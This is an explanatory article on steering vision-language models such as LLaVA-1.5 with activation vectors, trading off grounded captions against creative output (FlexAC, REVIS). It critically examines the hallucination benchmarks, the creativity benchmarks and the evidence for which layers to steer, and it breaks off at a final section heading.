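# Steering vision-language models between factual grounding and creative output without retraining

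## Vision-language models, hallucination and steering vectors

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It can turn a photograph and a written request into a caption, an answer to a question, a short story or an advertisement. A caption for a blind reader should mention only what the photograph shows, but a slogan that did the same would be dull. Developers can retrain a model to suit one kind of task, and users can ask for a different style in the prompt. Another option is steering, in which software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, or subtracts it, while the model writes. *FlexAC* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) subtracts one such list for more literal answers and adds it for more imaginative ones.

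### From pixels to the next word

Most vision-language models consist of a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A simple example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model built from public data (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Yuan and colleagues did most of their analysis on it. Its encoder, CLIP, takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches. For each of the 576 patches, it produces a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises what the patch contains and how it relates to the rest of the picture.

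A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a list of numbers of a fixed length. The patch summaries have a different length, so a connector converts them. The first LLaVA model, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, did this with a single matrix multiplication; LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. In the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, each patch's list grows from 1,024 to 5,120 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The converted summaries, called visual tokens, have the same format as word tokens, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the user's request and whatever it has written of the answer so far.

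The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives the count). At each layer every token has a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents that token at that point in the computation. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it on, which Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, write in essentially this form:

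hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Layerₗ(hₗ)

Here h is the hidden state of one token and l is the layer number. In each update, attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Because tokens attend only to earlier tokens and the image comes before the question, the hidden states of the visual tokens carry information about the image alone. Information from the image can reach the later text tokens, and therefore the answer, only through attention.

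People can inspect some of that visual information. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) decoded the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens into words, using the layer that normally predicts the model's next word. In the late layers, the decoded words often described the object in the corresponding image patch.

To choose the next token, the model converts the final hidden state of the last token into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. The software either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the sequence and repeats the procedure. No separate step checks the chosen token against the picture.

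### Why models name objects that are not there

A hallucination is content in an answer that the image does not support, most often an object that is absent from it. A grounded answer has no such content. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces hallucination to unbalanced statistics in the training images and to patterns the language model learned from text. The paper illustrates the influence of image statistics with objects that often appear in photographs with a dining table. Adding noise to the image made models hallucinate these objects more often. It illustrates the influence of text with a photograph of a black banana. Adding noise to this image lowered the probability of the word "black" and shifted the model towards "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

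In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 a clear picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model produced the token "seven" with or without the image. They also measured how much the image changed the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the divergence was 1.20 where the model answered correctly and 0.46 where it erred, so its predictions were closer to those it made without the image when it was wrong.

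Ren and colleagues also tested the image encoder by itself on questions that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong. In 83% of cases it judged correctly whether the object was present, and they conclude that the fault lies mainly with the language model. This is weaker support than it looks, because the precision and recall they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions. A detector that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well. Most of LLaVA-1.5's errors on these questions were therefore denials of objects that were in the picture, rather than invented objects.

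Weak visual evidence also contributes to hallucination. The encoder may represent small objects poorly, and the image makes up a shrinking share of the information as the answer gets longer (*Watch Closely*, 2025). Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, found that in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 the image influences the text mainly between layers 8 and 15, and that the middle layers attend much less to the image than to the written instructions. Low attention cannot fully explain hallucination, though, because *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and invented objects often receive the same amount of visual attention. Both findings can be true, since a model may attend too little to images in general without attending any less when it is about to make something up.

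In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing evidence from unused evidence. They trained a small classifier to detect whether the hidden states of the visual tokens contained the information needed for the right answer, and applied it to questions that the model had answered wrongly. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for classifier mistakes. When they increased attention to the relevant part of the image, they corrected these errors at twice the rate of errors where the classifier had found no evidence. Their questions concerned the colour, material or shape of an object in the picture, so the percentages do not apply directly to invented objects. The results still make it plausible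 that intervening inside the language model, without changing the encoder, could repair a large share of mistakes.

Language habits and visual evidence also interact. *DO-Bench* (2026) varied them one at a time. Cropping the image around the object corrected many cases in which the model had wrongly said the object was absent. When the textual context was strengthened and the image left unchanged, the model reversed many of its correct denials and said the object was present.

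### Association as a fault and as a resource

Suppose a model describes a photograph of a dining table and adds a vase that is not there. The vase is an error in a caption but ordinary invention in a short story about the same photograph, because stories need details that the photograph doesn't supply. A slogan depends even more on ideas that the picture suggests but does not contain.

Yuan and colleagues connect the two cases through a distinction from psychology. Convergent thinking relies on typical, factual associations and leads towards one correct answer, while divergent thinking uses unusual associations to produce many different or distant ideas. They hypothesize that hallucination and creativity in vision-language models arise from shared associative mechanisms, and that the task determines which of the two appears. They call how far an answer departs from the image towards related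 or remote ideas its associative strength. In one of their examples of image-based writing, the model mentions "cypress trees" when set to low associative strength and turns to "life and death" when set to high.

If the hypothesis is right and one tendency underlies both hallucination and creative output, then a direction found from a model's own hallucinated answers, which are easy to provoke, should also be useful for creative work.

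### Steering vectors

In its simplest form, steering changes a hidden state by adding a multiple of a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v has as many numbers as the hidden state h. The steering strength α is a single number whose magnitude sets how far h moves and whose sign sets the direction. When α is zero, the model behaves as usual. The software changes h at one or a few layers, typically for every token of the answer. The remaining layers then process the changed state h′, so the change affects the word scores indirectly.

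Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode many concepts as directions, so that moving a hidden state along a direction gives it more or less of the concept. The early evidence came from text-only language models, and later work on images followed the approach of three papers from 2023.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found that a simple classifier using one model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes) could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered. They selected the attention components that best separated true from false and shifted their outputs towards the true side. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5%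 to 65.1%. They also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, since a model can avoid falsehood by declining to comment, and they advised users to set the strength of the shift according to their needs.

Two months later Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a steering vector can be computed from a pair of prompts, without the optimisation earlier researchers had used to search for one. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. When this difference was added to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. A vector for weddings brought wedding-related words into more than 90% of continuations at the best layer, against about 2% without it.

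However, the difference between a single pair of prompts includes their accidental features as well as the intended contrast. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) cancels much of this noise by averaging the differences over hundreds of answer pairs. One of its vectors came from hallucinated and factual answers to text questions. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average probability of choosing the hallucinated answer was 0.54 without steering, 0.42 with the vector subtracted and 0.78 with it added. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse. FlexAC applies the same averaging and positive or negative multipliers to a vision-language model, and uses the positive direction for creative output.

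### What "training-free" includes and what access it needs

Papers often call steering training-free, which here means that the model's weights (the numbers set during training) are not updated and no auxiliary network is trained. A training-free method can still run the model on example data, record its hidden states and average them. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The difference in computing time is modest at that size and matters more for larger models.

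The definition excludes some methods that look similar. For example, Parekh and colleagues leave the main model unchanged but train a small network to predict a different steering vector for each input. Even with a training-free method, someone still has to pick the examples, the layers and the value of α, usually by trying several and comparing the results.

Steering also requires white-box access, meaning the software must read and overwrite the model's hidden states during the computation. Anyone who can download a model's weights and run them has this access. Customers who can only send prompts and receive text do not, which is why Yuan and colleagues state that FlexAC does not work on models such as ChatGPT. The only obstacle is access, so the company that runs such a model could steer it.

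Yuan and colleagues compare FlexAC with three earlier methods that all aim only at grounding. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng and colleagues, runs the model on the clean image and on a distorted copy, and lowers the scores of words that the distorted copy makes more likely. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced hallucination-aware direct preference optimisation (HA-DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the accurate one over the one containing a hallucination. Visual amplification fusion (VAF), from Yin and colleagues, strengthens attention from the text to the visual tokens in the middle layers. Of the three, only HA-DPO changes the model's weights.

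## How grounding and creativity are measured

Yuan and colleagues compared FlexAC with these methods on two measures of grounding, CHAIR and POPE, and two measures of creativity, VDAT and Creation-MMBench. The grounding measures check a model's answers against a list of the objects in a picture. No such list exists for creativity, so VDAT measures the distance between a picture and the words a model names, and Creation-MMBench uses another model to judge the answers. Scores on all four can improve for reasons that have little to do with grounding or creativity.

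### Counting invented objects

Researchers long graded captions by their similarity to human-written ones. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed that this method can miss invented objects. Given a photograph of a woman on the phone, one system described her as sitting on a bench that was not there, while another said only that she was talking on a phone. CIDEr, a standard similarity score, rated the incorrect caption higher, at 0.87 against 0.54.

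They proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I ("instance") is the percentage of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S ("sentence") is the percentage of captions that contain a hallucinated object. Lower scores are better. FlexAC's appendix swaps the two labels, but the original CHAIR paper, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) all use them as defined here. The error does not seem to affect FlexAC's results, which give unsteered LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR-S of 50.8% and a CHAIR-I of 14.3%. If those labels were swapped, the scores would implausibly mean that about half of all mentioned objects were hallucinated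 and that all the hallucinated objects appeared in about one in seven captions.

To compute CHAIR, software searches each caption for 80 kinds of object that annotators have marked in MSCOCO, a large public collection of photographs. A list of synonyms lets "player" count as a person, and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as real if annotators outlined it or a human-written caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions often left objects out. Using either source alone caused some real objects to be counted as invented.

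CHAIR therefore misses invented objects outside the 80 kinds, as well as wrong colours, numbers and positions. A caption that drifted from a landscape to thoughts of life and death would lose nothing unless it also named one of the listed objects. CHAIR also ignores omissions, which matters a great deal for steering. Suppose a model describes ten photographs that contain 50 listed objects between them, and then describes them again more briefly:

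| | Longer captions | Shorter captions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned | 40 | 32 |
| Invented objects | 5 | 2 |
| Captions with an invented object | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CHAIR-I | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| CHAIR-S | 40% | 20% |
| Real objects mentioned | 35 | 30 |
| Coverage | 70% | 60% |

Both CHAIR scores halved, but the model may be no better at distinguishing real objects from invented ones, because it dropped five real objects along with three invented ones. Stopping each caption a sentence early could have the same effect if invented objects tend to appear late. Rohrbach and colleagues found a mild tendency for them to do so even in short captions, where invented objects appeared on average at the sixth word of nine.

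CHAIR-S depends on caption length even when the error rate per object is constant. If each mentioned object independently has probability p of being invented, a caption with n mentions contains at least one invented object with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 12.5%, that probability is 41% for four mentions and 66% for eight.

Li, Du and colleagues found that changing only the instruction could greatly change a model's CHAIR scores. Asked for "a short caption", the original LLaVA wrote 64 words on average and had a CHAIR-S of 32.7%. Asked for "a brief description", it wrote 91 words and had a CHAIR-S of 62.7%. The change in wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR-I. InstructBLIP had the lowest scores, and its captions were about eight words long under both instructions. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between length and hallucination across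 the systems of 2018, but those systems wrote single sentences, whereas unsteered LLaVA-1.5 averages 97 words in FlexAC's tests.

The usual remedy is to report coverage (labeled "recall" in results tables), the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes it for this reason, and Yuan and colleagues report both coverage and average length alongside CHAIR. How much coverage is worth giving up for fewer invented objects depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over whether they preferred coverage or correctness.

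### Asking about one object at a time

Because CHAIR moved so much with the wording of the request, Li, Du and colleagues proposed a test that needs no captions. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", to which the model answers yes or no. The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three variants, which differ only in the absent objects:

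- **Random:** any listed objects that are not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

The adversarial variant is usually the hardest, since it targets the habit of adding whatever normally goes with a dining table.

The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (here, the share of present objects that the model confirms):

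F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. The original LLaVA came close to this on the random variant, where it answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and reached an F1 of 69% with an accuracy of only 54%. F1 therefore needs to be read alongside precision and recall, particularly if steering might change how often a model answers "yes".

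POPE also penalises a model for denying objects that are present, which is an error but not a hallucination. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5 makes this error more often than it says that absent objects are present, as it did on the questions from Ren and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues report a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 82.0% for the model, which imply about 270 errors of the first kind and 115 of the second in a variant with 3,000 questions. A method could therefore raise this model's POPE score a good deal by correcting denials, without reducing hallucination.

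POPE's answer key contains errors. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% had no clear one. For example, the key counted a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were unclear. After corrections, the model with the highest average F1 fell to tenth place out of 17. The top ten had been within 1.3 points of one another on the original labels, and FlexAC's gains on POPE are no larger than about 1.5 points. Since most of the mistakes are false "yes" labels, the original key also inflates the scores of models that say "yes" too easily.

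The *AMBER* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers both formats and checks for errors about attributes and relations as well as objects, without needing a model as a judge. It has 1,004 samples and gives written descriptions four scores, according to *Attention Reallocation* (2025). Two correspond to CHAIR-I and coverage, and a third, Hal, is the share of descriptions with any hallucination. The fourth, Cog, compares the objects a model mentions with a list of things people would be likely to imagine in the scene. Of all these grounding scores, Cog comes closest to what Yuan and colleagues mean by association, although they did not use AMBER.

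### Distance between words

VDAT adapts a test for people, the Divergent Association Task (DAT). Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, asked 8,914 participants to name ten words as different from each other as possible. Software then looked up an embedding for each word, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, give the score as

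DAT = 100 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ≠ⱼ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

where N is the number of words scored and vᵢ is the embedding of word i. The score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100. Only the first seven valid words count, which leaves 21 pairs. As an illustration with made-up values, let "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.7 and let each have a cosine of 0.1 with "thimble". The three distances are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is 70. In the sample of 9,297 people that Schapiro and colleagues use for comparison, the average was 78.3 and the standard deviation 6.7.

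McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* reports that people's DAT scores correlated with established creativity tests at least as strongly as those tests did with one another. But Olson says in the same article that the task "measures only a sliver of one type of creativity". It does not test whether an idea is useful, or whether the person can do anything with the words. A correlation found in people also may not hold for a model whose internal state has been altered. Schapiro and colleagues found that steering text models with an added vector raised their DAT scores but did not reliably improve human ratings on two longer creative tasks.

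### Naming things unrelated to a picture

In the Visual Divergent Association Test (VDAT), Yuan and colleagues show a model a photograph and ask for nouns unrelated to it. They use the same 500 MSCOCO photographs as for CHAIR and score the nouns with CLIP. CLIP has a text encoder as well as the image encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. Both produce embeddings in the same format, so the researchers can measure the distance between a photograph and a word.

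The paper does not give a formula for VDAT, and neither does the documentation of its code, *Flexible-Association-Control*. The description also leaves open whether distances between the nouns count, as they do in the DAT. The simplest reconstruction uses only distances from the image:

VDAT = 100 × average of (1 − cos(image, noun))

On this reading, unsteered LLaVA-1.5's score of 86.9 means an average cosine of 0.13. All the scores in the paper's main comparison, across three models and up to five methods, lie between 83.7 and 88.5. The comparison includes no score for people or for nouns drawn at random, so it is hard to judge how much a difference of one or two points matters.

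A model can also score low on VDAT because it misinterprets the task. Yuan and colleagues' survey showed human raters two answers to the request for ten unrelated objects. One listed a book, an apple, a guitar, a cake and six other everyday things. The other listed a train, a platform, trees and a fence, and repeated "signal" six times. The second answer reads like a description of a railway scene by a model that missed the word "unrelated" and then got stuck. A method that fixed this would raise the VDAT score by making the model follow the instruction better, even if the model became no more imaginative.

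In a survey meant to validate VDAT, fifteen people compared answers from one model, Qwen-VL, on 30 examples. For each example, they compared FlexAC's answer with those of the unsteered model, VCD and VAF, one at a time. The answers appeared in random positions without method names. More than 70% of the judgements favoured FlexAC and fewer than 6% favoured the alternative.

The result is clear, but the raters judged how unrelated the answers were, not how creative. Their instructions were to prefer more unrelated answers and to give earlier objects more weight. Their judgments support the claim that VDAT tracks what people see as unrelated. The test also rests on the assumption that unrelated nouns are a sign of creativity, which the survey did not examine. The reported results compare only whole methods, so they do not show whether individual answers with higher VDAT scores received better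 ratings.

### Judging creative writing

*Creation-MMBench* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to ordinary creative work. It has 765 cases across 51 tasks, from writing stories and social media posts to planning lessons and interpreting advertisements. Each case includes one or more images, a role for the model to play, and detailed instructions. In one, the model plays an adventurer and must write the day's travel journal from a photograph. When Fang and colleagues removed the images, the models they tested did much worse, so general writing skill is not enough to do well on the benchmark.

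OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer in two ways. The visual factuality score, which Yuan and colleagues call visual fidelity, rates the answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist of facts about the images in that case. The reward score compares the answer with a baseline answer to the same case. GPT-4o picks one of five verdicts, from "much better" (+2) to "much worse" (−2), and multiplying the average verdict by 50 gives a scale from −100 to +100. GPT-4o compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

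Fang and colleagues use GPT-4o's own answers as the baseline. Yuan and colleagues compare each steered model with its unsteered version, so their rewards cannot be compared with the published rankings, or directly between base models. A reward of 10 corresponds to an average verdict of +0.2, equivalent to 20 more "somewhat better" verdicts than "somewhat worse" ones in every 100 comparisons. Because the unsteered model's reward is zero by construction, the improvement from steering can be reported as a difference but not as a ratio.

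The reward also measures more than creativity. Its criteria include structure, style, fluency, compliance with the role and instructions, and depth of reflection on the image. An answer can therefore win by being more fluent or following instructions more closely, without any new ideas. Fang and colleagues list the average length of each model's answers but do not adjust the reward for it, so any bias the judge has toward longer answers would also affect the reward.

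To check GPT-4o's reliability as a judge, four volunteers compared answers to 102 questions. GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent with theirs 92% of the time when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, and 89% when it saw only one order. That check compared answers from three separate models with GPT-4o's, but the differences between a model and its own steered version may be smaller and harder to judge.

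### Finding a connection

*MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11,497 items, is based on a different view of association. In its larger task, a model receives two distantly related things, such as pictures of an armadillo and of Kevlar fabric, and must explain what links them (both protect). In the other task, the model must identify how two things are related and apply the same relation to a third. For example, the bald eagle is America's national symbol and basketball was invented there, so a lion, which stands for England, should lead to football.

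In MM-OPERA, a model judge grades each answer from 0 to 4 for accuracy, logic and insight, and gives 0 to answers with factual errors or fabrications. "Kevlar" might be an excellent VDAT answer to a photograph of an armadillo because the two seem unrelated, but it earns points in MM-OPERA only if the model can say what they have in common. A model that produced random nouns could do well on VDAT but would fail MM-OPERA. Yuan and colleagues did not test FlexAC on MM-OPERA, so their word-naming results do not show whether steering helps a model find meaningful connections.

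MM-OPERA also has difficulty separating originality from quality. Huang and colleagues treat the share of answers that score exactly 3 points as a sign of divergent thinking, reasoning that such answers make sense but differ from the reference answer. But their grading scale describes a 3-point answer as one that "lacks key insights or completeness".

### Distance within an answer and diversity across answers

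A model can score well on the DAT while giving the same ten words every time, because the test measures how far apart the words are within each list. Schapiro and colleagues found that six text models tended strongly to repeat words across lists. On average, a model drew 25.5% of its words from the ten it used most. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families.

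They measured this repetition separately from the DAT score. One measure is the share of all words that the ten most frequent ones account for. Another is entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

where p(w) is the share of all the words produced that are the word w. If a model gives the same ten words in each of 100 runs, its entropy is ln 10, or 2.3. If it never repeats a word, the 1,000 words give an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The average DAT score could be identical in both cases. For longer texts, Schapiro and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding and average the cosine between answers to the same prompt, so that a higher value means more repetition.

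VDAT scores each list against its own photograph, so it cannot detect when a model repeats a list for different photographs. "Apple" and "guitar" appear both in the survey's railway example and in FlexAC's creative answer to a picture of a snowboarder. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but a stock list of household objects could score well on most outdoor photographs. Creation-MMBench does not measure diversity either. Fang and colleagues have each model pick the most probable token at every step, so a second run on the same case should reproduce the first answer.

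## Which layers separate grounded from invented answers

The obvious choice is to steer the layers where hidden states differ most between grounded answers and answers with invented objects. Yuan and colleagues looked for such layers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and chose three near the middle. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) steered the same model at its second-to-last layer. Steering reduced hallucination in both cases.

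### Measuring the distance between two answers

Yuan and colleagues collected two descriptions of each of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs. One was the model's ordinary answer, which they treated as grounded. For the other, they blurred the image and asked the model to include imagined objects. But about half of LLaVA-1.5's ordinary captions contain an invented object in their own CHAIR test, so they were comparing ordinary captions with captions that had many more inventions.

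They put both descriptions into a multiple-choice prompt, recorded the hidden states for each choice and measured how far apart the two were at all 32 layers (0 to 31). The cosine distance (one minus the cosine, as in the DAT) was low in layers 0 to 9 and peaked in layers 10 to 15. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance was also low in the early layers but kept increasing through layer 31.

The two measures can disagree because cosine distance depends only on the angle between two hidden states, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. For two states of equal length r at an angle θ,

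Euclidean distance = r × √(2(1 − cos θ))

The Euclidean distance can therefore grow while the angle shrinks, if the states get longer fast enough. Suppose two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine distance of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If a layer adds (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4). The cosine distance drops to 0.04, but the Euclidean distance is still 1.41. If later layers double both states, the Euclidean distance rises to 2.83 and the cosine distance stays at 0.04.

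Cosine distance may be lower after layer 15 only because both states have gained a large component in common, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinction between the two answers. Plots by Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the distinction persists. The researchers used principal component analysis, which projects the hidden states onto the directions along which they vary most. The two groups overlapped at layer 0 but separated from around layer 12 onward, and more clearly in the deeper layers.

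### Replacing one hidden state with the other

The growing Euclidean distance left open whether the deep layers add to the difference themselves or only carry forward what the middle layers produced. To find out, Yuan and colleagues ran the model on the hallucinated version, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the grounded one, and let the remaining layers continue from there. With H for hallucinated, G for grounded and m for the layer of the replacement, the modified state h̃ at layer l is

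h̃ₗ = hₗᴴ, if l < m

h̃ₗ = Fₗ(… Fₘ₊₁(hₘᴳ)), if l ≥ m

where Fₗ is the whole computation of layer l. They then measured how far the modified run remained from the grounded one, both at the last layer and on average over the layers after m:

average remaining distance = 1/(L − m) × Σ D(h̃ᵢ, hᵢᴳ), for i from m + 1 to L

Here L is the last layer and D is either the cosine or the Euclidean distance. A small result means that the later layers stayed close to the grounded run after the replacement.

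Replacing the state in layers 0 to 9 barely changed the later distances, while replacing it in layers 10 to 15 reduced them sharply. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are the main source of associative behaviour and that the deep layers mostly pass it on.

How much this shows depends on which tokens' hidden states the researchers replaced, which they do not specify. They cannot have replaced all of them. Each layer computes its output only from the hidden states it receives, so replacing every token's state at layer m would make all later layers repeat the grounded run exactly. The remaining distance would then be zero for every m, but they found that most of it survived when they replaced states in the shallowest layers.

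Replacing only the final token's hidden state could also reproduce the grounded run. Yuan and colleagues modelled their prompts on those of Panickssery and colleagues, in which the two versions differ only in the answer letter at the end. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their hidden states are the same in both versions, and replacing the answer letter's state would remove the only difference. For any distance to remain, the two runs must also have differed in tokens that the researchers did not replace. The two descriptions may have appeared in a different order, since the researchers recorded hidden states for both orders.

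A partial replacement, which leaves some tokens unchanged, would explain the pattern. After a replacement at layer 5, attention in later layers can bring the hallucinated content back from the unchanged tokens. By layer 13, most of that content has already reached the token being replaced, so little arrives afterward to undo the change. On this reading, information about the two descriptions reaches that token in layers 10 to 15. The model may not invent objects in those layers, since both descriptions were already in the prompt. The researchers also measured distances between hidden states in this experiment, not changes in the model's output.

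Yuan and colleagues describe replacements in layers 16 to 31 as having limited impact. Replacing the state at layer 31 makes the last-layer distance zero by definition, so they can't mean that the distance stayed high. They probably mean that the remaining distance had already fallen by about layer 14 and that replacing deeper states made little further difference. That would support their view that the deep layers add little new information about the two answers.

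The middle layers may also matter for reasons unrelated to association. LLaVA-1.5's language model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. When Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, steering worked best at or around layer 13 for all seven behaviours they tested, including hallucination, flattery and refusal. Hidden states for opposite behaviours began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the model. One would therefore expect a peak in layers 10 to 15 from this language model and a multiple-choice prompt, whatever the contrast. This range also overlaps with the layers where Yin and colleagues found that the image most influences the text.

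### Steering at different depths

The more direct evidence comes from steering the model and scoring its answers. Yuan and colleagues steered shallow, middle and deep layers of Qwen-VL in turn. Subtracting the vector in the middle layers gave the best CHAIR scores, and adding it there gave the highest VDAT scores. Steering the shallow or deep layers had little effect on either measure. They found similar peaks in LLaVA-1.5 and in DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, a smaller open model, and chose three neighbouring layers in each:

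| Model | Layers steered | Layers in the model | Position (layer number / total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11–13 | 32 | 34–41% |
| Qwen-VL | 15–17 | 32 | 47–53% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 4–6 | 12 | 33–50% |

The best layers to steer differ even between models of the same depth. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL both have 32 layers, but their steered layers do not overlap, so steering a new model requires repeating the search. The released code, *Flexible-Association-Control*, covers only Qwen-VL and uses layers 15 to 17 by default.

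Yuan and colleagues chose the layers using CHAIR and VDAT, the same measures they used to report the method's success, and they mention no separate set of images for making the choice. Choosing the best of several options by their test scores tends to make the final score higher than it would be on new images.

The comparison between depths may also be uneven, because the same steering strength α does not push every layer equally. The steering vector is the average difference between hallucinated and grounded states. By the formula above, when two states have equal length, their difference is short relative to the states themselves if the cosine distance is small. A vector from a shallow or deep layer is therefore likely to turn the hidden state less than one from a middle layer at the same α. This could account for some of the middle layers' advantage. Giving every layer a push of the same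 size relative to its hidden state would show how much.

### Searching backwards from the last layer

Wu and colleagues chose their layer by a different rule. Their steering vector represents what the image adds to the model's hidden state, after they remove a component associated with guessing. To choose where to add it, they asked yes-or-no questions about objects in 100 MSCOCO photographs and recorded the hidden states for the model's right and wrong answers. They gave each hidden state h a risk score based on its angle to the steering vector v at that layer:

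R(h) = −cos(h, v)

A high score means that the state points away from the visual direction. The software starts at the last layer and works backwards. It stops at the first layer where wrong answers have a higher average risk than right ones:

chosen layer = the largest l for which average R(wrong) − average R(right) > 0

The rule picks the deepest layer at which the difference between the two groups is above zero, however small. If the difference is tiny at the last layer and large in the middle, the rule still picks the last layer. The chosen layer may therefore be far from where the groups first separate or differ most.

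In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rule picked layer 27, which is the last of the model's 28 layers if the count starts at 0 and the second-last if it starts at 1. Wu and colleagues compared it with the four layers before it, using a steering strength of 1.6 for all five. They also scored each version on MM-Vet, which uses a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions about images. The questions test skills such as recognition, reading text and spatial awareness.

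| Layer steered | CHAIR-S (lower is better) | CHAIR-I (lower is better) | POPE F1 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 8.1 | 87.1 | 70.2 |
| 23 | 37.0 | 9.8 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
| 24 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 86.2 | 68.0 |
| 25 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 83.4 | 68.6 |
| 26 | 32.0 | 9.7 | 84.2 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 25.0 | 8.2 | 89.7 | 72.2 |

Steering at layer 27 scored best of the five layers on every measure, while steering at layer 23 made the model worse than no steering. But the CHAIR scores come from only 100 images, so each caption is worth one point of CHAIR-S. With steering at layer 27, six fewer captions contained an invented object than with no steering, and 12 fewer than with steering at layer 23. The share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed from the unsteered model. The improvement in POPE is stronger evidence for layer 27 because it was measured on thousands of questions.

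Wu and colleagues call layer 23 shallow, but it is more than 80% of the way through the model. They report no results for the middle layers, which in a 28-layer model would be roughly layers 10 to 15. Their table therefore supports choosing layer 27 over nearby layers, but not over the depths that Yuan and colleagues prefer.

### Why the two searches disagree

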